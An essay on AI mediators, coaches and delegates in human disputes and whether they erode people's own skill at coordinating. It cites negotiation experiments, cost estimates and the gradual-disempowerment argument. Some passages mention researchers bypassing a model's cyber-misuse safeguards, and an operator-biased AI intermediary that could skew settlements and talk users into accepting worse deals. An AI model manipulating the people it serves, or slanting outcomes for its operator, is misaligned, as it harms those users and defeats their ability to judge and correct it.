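A coach can also teach skills that make people better at bargaining but make it harder for them to reach agreement on their own. ACE advises a buyer who hopes to pay $12,000 for a car to open at $10,800 or less. If the seller has already asked for $14,000, it advises opening at $10,000 or less, so that the midpoint between the two offers is no higher than $12,000. This is standard advice for bargaining over a single price and may well get the buyer a better deal. But if a similar coach trained the seller, the two would start further apart.

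### Advisers, coaches and delegates compared

*Choose Your Agent* compared three kinds of help in the same game. Its 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the others accepted or declined. Every group played one game with an adviser, one with a delegate, and one with a coach, which commented on moves players had planned themselves. The same AI model powered all three, and players could ignore its help.

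| Help available | Players who liked it best | Change in the group's gains | Proposals that led to a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points | 51% |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points | 48% |

The remaining 21% preferred no AI. The gains are percentages of the most a group could have earned, and are measured against groups in an earlier study who had no AI and earned 53.7% of that maximum. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers corrected for making three comparisons.

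The delegate probably had an advantage because nobody could shrink its offers. It proposed larger trades than people usually do, while people who edited the adviser's suggestions tended to make them smaller. The researchers point out that small, even swaps may be a way to show fairness and build trust. Neighbours would benefit from that, but the participants were strangers in a one-hour experiment and had no use for it.

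The coach left people the most to do, but they made little use of its comments. Only 30.5% changed their offer after hearing them, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, people stuck to their first answer 96% of the time. Time pressure may partly explain this, since players had a minute per turn and the AI took about ten seconds of it to reply.

The experiment didn't test how well people traded alone afterwards. Groups did no better in their third game than in their first, so there was no sign that they learned much from any kind of help. But three games may be too few to tell.

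### An AI that rearranges a group

In those experiments, the AI helped people with particular conversations or trades. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI that worked on a whole group by recommending who should deal with whom. Groups of 16 people played 15 rounds of a game in which each player was linked to some of the others, called neighbours. To cooperate, a player paid 0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour received 0.10. This made the game a social dilemma, because cooperating cost the player money but gave the neighbours twice as much. After each round, the AI suggested links to add or cut, and players could refuse.

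| Who recommended changes | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| Nobody, links fixed | 42.8% |
| A program that picked links at random | 57.0% |
| A program that separated cooperators from others | 61.2% |
| The AI | 77.7% |

Cooperation started at about 70% on average, and only the AI raised it. It did this by moving selfish players into small neighbourhoods of people who nearly all cooperated, rather than shutting them out. Selfish players still earned more than cooperators, so immediate self-interest can't fully explain why people kept cooperating. They may have been following their neighbours' example.

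The AI made recommendations until the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether its effect would have lasted without them. Even if cooperation had continued, the reason might have been the network the AI had built rather than anything people had learned. A better test would switch the AI off after ten rounds and then move everyone into new groups.

McKee and colleagues turned the AI's approach into a simple rule that people could keep using, and it worked equally well in 14 new groups. The rule rarely recommended cutting a cooperator's link to a selfish player in the first round (4.8%) but usually did so in the last (72.2%). A residents' committee could follow a similar rule without a computer, by being patient with a newcomer who doesn't help and protecting the others if nothing changes. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues,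 2025) describes another rule that people could understand, based on an AI's policy for sharing out a common resource. Players liked the rule better than the original policy.

### Design choices and what they cost

People get more practice if they make the first proposal. The trained mothers held back their own solutions, and their children found more themselves, though each quarrel took nearly three minutes longer. An AI can hold back at first and still contribute ideas later. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people first negotiated the sale of a web address on their own. An AI then interviewed each of them privately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted. This order also makes honesty safer, because a buyer who hid being in a hurry while the price was open can admit it once the price is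 fixed.

The AI kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 deals and added terms such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. Both sides accepted the revision in 87% of pairs. Only 12 of the 75 pairs had agreed on anything besides price before the AI revised their deal, so the AI was still finding the extra terms for them. A withdrawal test would be needed to show whether they would look for such terms in their next negotiation.

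When people make the decision themselves, they will sometimes turn down a good deal. Ten of Yang and Nyarko's 75 pairs kept their original agreement because at least one side refused the revision. In the chip game, the difference between the delegate and the coach was about six points of the possible gains. But people also get practice in judging offers and settling for themselves, as the children in Smith and Ross's study did. Autobraking similarly left drivers to work out who should go first.

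Making people live with the consequences of failing is harsher. Bolton and Katok's bargainers learned faster when a dispute left them with nothing, but 18% of their negotiations ended that way in the first six rounds. *Rehearsal* suggests a gentler substitute, because a user who fails in an argument with a chatbot loses nothing and can see what might have worked better. This may not teach people everything that a real loss does, since they know they are arguing with a chatbot and won't have to face it the next day.

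Explaining a suggestion gives people more to read, but it doesn't necessarily lower their performance. The mathematics tutor that gave hints raised practice scores by more than the ordinary chatbot did. But an explanation does little if people can skip it. The adviser in the chip game gave a reason for every suggestion, and most people who asked it for an offer sent the offer unchanged. The counsellors in Louie and colleagues' study, by contrast, got comments on their own attempts and then had to try again.

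The evidence that help should fade is weaker, since Kramer and colleagues only observed families and didn't run an experiment. Fading also has the least certain drawback, because people settle fewer disputes while they are still learning, and how many fewer depends on how fast they learn.

### Ten bills

Suppose Nadia and Tom share a flat and argue about bills. Tom works from home and heats the flat all day, while Nadia is away most weekends. They give an AI access to the meter and their calendars, and let it split the bills. It charges Tom £105 of January's £180 gas bill and Nadia £75, and collects the money. It handles this bill and the next nine in a minute each, and all ten get paid on time. But Nadia never learns that Tom's room is damp, or tells him that she would happily pay half if he cleaned the bathroom.

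The same AI could instead start as a mediator, become a coach and then leave. The times below are invented.

| Bills | What the AI does | What Nadia and Tom do | Minutes per bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Sets ground rules, asks what each wants and why, gives options only if they are stuck | Make proposals and decide | 30 |
| 4–6 | Waits until they have a deal, then suggests and explains one improvement | Negotiate alone, then accept or refuse it | 20 |
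| 7–8 | Comments once the bill is settled | Negotiate alone | 15 |
| 9–10 | Nothing | Everything | 10 |

This takes 200 minutes instead of 10. Suppose they also miss two deadlines and pay a £10 late fee each time. The AI could have prevented the late fees by paying the bill itself, but then they would have lost nothing by holding out. It should still step in before the supplier cuts off the gas.

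If the AI withdraws on a schedule, Nadia and Tom may not be ready. But if it came back whenever they got stuck, and Tom usually did well from its suggestions, he would have a reason to get stuck. Dreikurs had the same worry about children who fight to attract a parent. The AI could ask Nadia and Tom for one more serious offer each before it returned, an idea borrowed from double-offer arbitration.

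The flatmates could easily misjudge whether the coaching had worked. If the first bill is January's, the ninth is September's, and with little heating to argue about, they would probably settle it quickly even if they had learned nothing. A withdrawal test would avoid this mistake if the comparison flatmates had bills from the same months.

Coaching would be the wrong choice if Tom bullied Nadia. SAARA (2025), a University of New Hampshire initiative on sibling aggression, warns parents that mediation will not work, and could make things worse, when one child persistently harms a less powerful one. A coach that stopped after eight bills, as planned, would leave Nadia alone with a bully who had learned to sound reasonable. She would need someone who could protect her, and the AI should help her find that person.

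### Who would pay for the slower version?

Nadia and Tom probably wouldn't win back the extra 190 minutes that coaching takes. Suppose that without the AI, coached flatmates need 10 minutes to settle a bill and uncoached ones need 40. Coaching then saves 30 minutes each time the AI is unavailable, so it takes seven such bills to recover the time. If the AI is unavailable for one monthly bill in twenty, that will take more than ten years.

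The calculation leaves out quarrels that no app handles, such as those about the bathroom, and the benefit to other people. Tom's next flatmate will gain if Tom has learned to explain why he needs the heating on, but has no say in which version Tom chooses now. Even people who pay nothing extra may not want a coach, since only 15% of players in *Choose Your Agent* preferred one.

Providers have little financial reason to help people learn to coordinate on their own. A company that charges per dispute loses income when users learn to settle disputes themselves, and one that sells subscriptions risks cancellations. Codreanu (2026) argues in *Cooperation After the Algorithm* that speed and profit favour minimal oversight of AI systems while users remain liable for the errors. That argument is theoretical and concerns mistakes, but it also applies to lost skills, because the provider gets the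 income now and users bear any loss later.

The best candidates to pay for this kind of help are organisations that must handle the disputes people can't settle themselves, such as universities with student housing, large landlords and courts. British Columbia's tribunal already funds a free online adviser that often starts by telling people to contact the other side. But a public body also has to justify its budget, and it can report the cases it closed more easily than the disputes that never reached it.

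It would be easier for people to practise before a dispute than during one. A university could give new tenants 25 minutes of practice with a simulated flatmate when they move in, and then let an app split their bills. The tenants would probably need to repeat the practice, since nobody knows how long the benefit found in *Rehearsal* lasts.

Yang and Nyarko's approach, in which people negotiate first and the AI then improves the deal, might even cover its own costs. The only delay is a short interview, and participants rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those without the AI. Some of that difference may have come from the attention they received rather than the terms, but a company could still sell the service on the strength of higher satisfaction.

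## Would the loss matter if the AI kept working?

Nadia and Tom would need more than ten years to recover the time they spent learning to split their own bills, and they would recover it only because the AI was sometimes unavailable. If the AI never failed, they might never recover it. People often drop skills for this reason. For example, few drivers can harness a horse, and people don't expect them to practise in case cars stop working.

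Losing the ability to settle quarrels might not leave people worse off, as long as the AI settles them well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that deferring to an AI is not a problem in itself, but can become one if it leaves people with distorted beliefs about reality or value judgements that aren't really theirs. Joe, for example, can let an app set the quiet hours and still have his own opinion about drums.

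### Bargains that people can't make alone

People who have no affordable way to settle a dispute have the most to gain from an AI's help. Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps £400 of a tenant's deposit, and a lawyer charges £200 an hour. Two hours of advice would cost as much as the tenant could win, so many tenants would let it go. An AI that recovered £300 for them in ten minutes would, like Walmart's bot, take no practice away from them.

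AI might also broker agreements too large for anyone to reach by talking. Economists call what it takes to make a deal "transaction costs". Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, divides these into the costs of finding the right people, negotiating terms and enforcing the agreement.

Suppose a factory would gain £100,000 a year from a night shift, and the noise would bother each of 10,000 residents as much as losing £6 a year. The total harm is £60,000, so a deal could benefit everyone. If the factory pays every resident £8, it keeps £20,000 and each resident comes out £2 ahead. But somebody has to reach 10,000 agreements, which at ten minutes each would take about 42 weeks of full-time work. If each agreement costs more than £4 to arrange, the transaction costs exceed the £40,000 left after subtracting the harm, and the deal isn't worth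 making.

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle such conflicts privately if bargaining were easy enough. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes to make it easy by giving everyone an AI agent that bargains based on their preferences. Joe's agent could tell the factory's agent that he minds noise much more on weeknights than on Saturdays, and the agents of all 10,000 residents could form a coalition at once and name a joint price. Governments could pay for a basic agent for people who can't afford one, much as they pay for public defenders. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect agents that act for consumers to reduce transaction costs greatly.

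However much they practised talking to neighbours, 10,000 people could not do this unaided, so an AI that did it would crowd out very little self-coordination. Krier works at Google DeepMind, but the essay is a personal one. It describes a possible future, not a working system.

Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with residents who hold out for more. Each resident privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the figures into a single offer that pays everyone the same. Krier argues that residents then do best by being honest, because asking for too much could prevent the deal and wouldn't raise the payment. That is true for most residents but not for the one whose figure sets the price. If three residents would accept £4, £6 and £8, and all must agree, the payment has to be £8. The third could ask for £9 and get it, if the factory can afford it. Krier also suggests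 a recurring tax on whatever price people claim, which would make high claims expensive to maintain.

Somebody must also decide who has which rights before the bargaining starts. In the example, the night shift goes ahead whether residents have a right to quiet or the factory has a right to make noise. The residents gain £20,000 in total if they have a right to quiet, but lose £60,000 if they don't, because they can't afford to buy the factory out. Krier leaves the choice of rights to existing law and democratic politics, and relies on courts to make the factory pay. Agents might help with both tasks, but the proposal still depends on people who can run a legislature and agree on what is fair.

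The agents would also need to know why people want things. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a ranking of someone's preferences leaves out the reasons behind them. An agent that knows only that Joe prefers silence to £8 can't tell whether he needs to sleep before a shift or is annoyed with the factory this week. The paper proposes richer models of what people value, which could guide AI market intermediaries and negotiation systems that look for gains on both sides. It describes this approach as "still mostly theoretical".

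### Insurance against losing the AI

One argument for keeping the ability anyway is that AI help can disappear, as happened on a small scale in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected organisations. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

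The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. A mediation centre that used the model for noise complaints would have lost it for 19 days over a problem unrelated to its work. The models were so new that few people could have come to depend on them, but a government could do the same to a model that people had used for years.

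The argument also assumes that people who are out of practice would cope worse during an outage. This is plausible for people who never learned to negotiate, but much less certain for people who once knew how. Finally, it assumes that the yearly burden of staying in practice is smaller than the chance of an outage that year multiplied by the extra harm the outage would do to people out of practice.

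Suppose the AI in the town with 100 disputes a year now settles all of them. All the numbers are invented. If the AI failed, people who had stayed in practice would settle 78% of disputes, and people who were out of practice would settle 70%. Each unsettled dispute costs the people involved £2,000.

| Outage | Chance in a year | Extra cost if people are out of practice | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
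| 19 days | 10% | £800 | £80 |
| A whole year | 1% | £16,000 | £160 |
| A whole year, with ten times as many disputes | 0.5% | £160,000 | £800 |

The last row represents a disaster, such as a war or a flood, that disables the AI and also gives people much more to quarrel about. The expected cost of being out of practice is £1,040 a year. If the residents could stay in practice by settling 20 disputes a year themselves, and each dispute took four extra hours worth £15 an hour, practice would cost £1,200 a year, slightly more than it would save.

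This is the best reply to the insurance argument, but it depends heavily on the rarest outage. If its chance were 1% instead of 0.5%, the expected cost would be £1,840 and practice would be well worth it. Nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely. On the other hand, the table assumes people learn nothing during a year without AI, when they would probably recover some skill. They might not recover if the AI got worse instead of vanishing, because hysteresis could keep them relying on it.

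### Power over the settlement

An AI can work without interruption and still treat people unfairly. Whoever runs an AI intermediary can influence the terms it proposes. The homeowner would settle for as little as $6,000 and the builder would pay up to $7,000, so both would accept $6,100 as well as $6,500. If the AI proposed the lower amount in 10,000 such cases, homeowners would lose $4 million, even though every case would settle.

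The operator also needs a reason to do this. A court or a charity may not have one, but a company that depends on builders for its income does. A builder has dozens of disputes and chooses the service repeatedly, while most homeowners use it once.

The argument also assumes that people who no longer negotiate can't tell when a deal is bad, just as people with the weaker model in Anthropic's market couldn't. Asking users whether they are satisfied may not reveal a bad deal, because the AI may have talked them into liking it. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it becomes hard to distinguish what users wanted from what the AI suggested and they accepted.

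People already depend on surgeons and lawyers whose work they can't judge. They rely on professional standards, inspections and lawsuits, and they could do the same with AI. An auditor might find bias more easily in an AI than in a human mediator. A homeowner sees only their own settlement, but an auditor can compare thousands of the AI's settlements and notice that they cluster near the least homeowners would accept.

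This reply works only if auditors can see the records and have the power to act on what they find. It is weakest when the operator is a government. Krier acknowledges that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power later, because no outside body can enforce a contract against them. He argues that public records and automated audits would help deter abuse, but a government that controlled the AI intermediary might also control the audits. A biased model could also harm more people than a biased human mediator, because it could skew every settlement in a country at once.

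### Collective control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI rebelling or making a sudden leap in ability. Its premise is that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they need human work and thought to function. For example, a government that lives off oil revenue can ignore its citizens more easily than one that depends on them for taxes and soldiers.

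Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken as AI takes over the work. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software, and a state with AI surveillance might stop a protest before it starts. In the milder version of their scenario, people live comfortably but decide less and less. In the extreme version, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

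People might prevent this if they organised in time, so it would matter if AI had crowded out their ability to organise. But even people who can organise may lack the power to force a change.

| | People can organise | People can't organise |
|---|---|---|
| Employers and governments need them | A strike or boycott can force a change | They have power but can't use it together |
| Employers and governments don't need them | They can agree on demands but can't enforce them | They can do neither |

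Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with people losing power, whereas crowding out would make people less able to coordinate on their own. Losing that ability would do the most harm early on, while people still had enough power to change course. Once employers and governments no longer needed them, being good at organising would help much less.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. People who feel threatened tend to fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and US screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand limits on AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

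These people hadn't spent decades relying on AI when they organised, so their example doesn't show what a more dependent generation would do. Jedlička also concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Still, the objection has some merit, because protesting takes different skills from settling a quarrel. Joe and Marta might fail to agree about drums but still march together against the factory's night shift.

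Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice what was happening and stop it, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion. Even a successful remedy can create a new dependence. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and shares out the proceeds, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

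A different reply is that people can delegate a great deal without giving up control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely hand over decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly defines humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset goals, but warns that many small delegations, each reasonable, can add up to a loss of that capacity.

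By this standard, a residents' association could let an AI collect its dues for fifty years and still be in control, as long as its members could meet, vote and dismiss the AI. They would lose control if they could no longer agree on what should replace it. So people can safely give up a lot of everyday coordination, but not the ability to decide together how much to delegate.

### Conflicts worth keeping

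The other arguments value self-coordination for what it protects, but the Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie thought taking part in a conflict was also valuable for its own sake. In *Conflicts as Property* (1977), he argued that lawyers and other professionals steal conflicts from the people they belong to. He described a village hearing in Tanzania about a broken engagement. The man wanted his gifts back, and relatives and neighbours joined the argument about what she owed him for things she had already used. In a modern criminal court, the victim loses twice, first to the offender and then to the state, which takes over the case. Christie proposed neighbourhood courts with few experts, where ordinary people would discuss what had happened and what the offender could do to put it right.

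Christie's first premise is that people gain something from working through a conflict even if the result is no better. They have to say what they think is right, and may learn why the other person acted as they did. Joe, for example, learned that Marta didn't know how thin the floor was. His second premise is that people lose this when someone else takes over. If both are true, a delegate that gets Joe the same quiet hours still leaves him worse off in one respect.

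The legal scholar Owen Fiss objected to private deals for almost the opposite reason. In *Against Settlement* (1984), he argued that settlements often reflect who can afford to wait, because an injured worker may need money at once while the employer doesn't. He also held that courts exist to interpret and enforce public values as well as to end disputes. Suppose a company pays a worker to drop a discrimination claim. The worker may be content, but no court has ruled on whether the company's conduct was lawful, and the company may go on treating others the same way. This is a loss to justice, apart from the loss of a precedent.

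Fiss's argument supports public courts more than it supports people coordinating on their own. He complained that people who favoured settlement pictured the typical lawsuit as a quarrel between two neighbours of roughly equal power. Joe and Marta are such neighbours, so he gives them little reason to avoid an AI. His argument applies more to an AI that quietly settles thousands of claims against the same employer. Such an AI could partly meet his objection by publishing its reasons and sending cases of public importance to court.

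The best reply to Christie is that many people don't want their conflicts. Someone whose neighbour has threatened them may be relieved to hand the conflict over, and even Joe may prefer to spend the evening with his children. An AI that coaches or mediates can also leave Joe and Marta to have the conversation that Christie valued, so his argument mainly counts against AI delegates and arbitrators.

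Leaving people out may also cause practical problems. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues that an arrangement coordinates people only while they accept it, and that they may resist or evade it if they have no real say. Residents who had no part in making the ten o'clock rule might be more likely to break it, even if it was fair.

### Competing AIs and people who stay in practice

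These arguments are easier to answer if people can choose among several independent AI intermediaries, or if only some people need to keep the ability to coordinate on their own.

| Argument | If several independent AIs compete | Who has to keep the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Mostly fails, unless the AIs go down together | A few people in each town |
| Power | Weaker, but survives where one side picks the AI | People who can recognise an unfair deal and act on it |
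| Collective control | Survives | Enough people to vote, strike or boycott together |
| Intrinsic value | Survives | Everyone who wants the benefit |

The easiest way to guard against losing one AI is to have another. In June 2026, someone using Fable 5 to split a gas bill could have switched to an older model that did it just as well. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the export control was hard to sustain because comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

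Backups help much less if they tend to fail together. Suppose each of two services is down on 2% of days. If their failures are independent, both are down on about one day every seven years. If half of each service's failures come from a shared cause, such as a government order or a power cut, both are down on nearly four days a year.

A government could plausibly disrupt several AI services at once. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The Trump administration has since drawn up a framework for advanced models, which the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the administration hasn't published the framework,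 so it is unclear which models it covers. A town that wanted a dependable backup might do better with a small model on its own computers than with a second American cloud service.

Competition also limits the power of whoever runs an AI, because people can get a second opinion. If one AI proposes $6,100 and another proposes $6,500, the homeowner has learned something without knowing how to haggle. Krier expects users to abandon agents that serve them badly. But people's preference for flattering chatbots suggests they may not choose well. And where companies write an arbitrator into their standard terms, AI services compete to please the companies.

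Competition could make the loss of collective control worse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and governments will hand more decisions to AI because those that hold back will fall behind their rivals. People who wanted to slow this down would have to agree on limits that applied to all the competitors. Organising through an AI whose owner had no stake in the outcome would help, but they would still need to trust each other enough to act.

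A few practised people can provide much of the insurance. Suppose four volunteers in the town keep their skills by each handling two disputes a year in place of the AI. At four extra hours per dispute and £15 an hour, this costs £480 a year. If they could settle three quarters of the extra disputes that an outage would leave unsettled, they would save an expected £780 a year. Their practice would therefore be worth the cost, even though it wasn't worth it for the whole town to practise.

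Specialists can check whether an AI is fair, but they can't go on strike for everyone else. Union members must be willing to risk their own wages because they expect the others to do the same, and one skilled organiser can't create that trust among thousands of people. Collective control therefore requires many more people to stay in practice, though mainly at acting in groups and not necessarily at settling private quarrels.

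People can't get the benefit Christie described by having a specialist practise for them. But they may also decline it, so his argument gives a landlord or a town reason to let people talk to each other before an AI steps in, without forcing them to.
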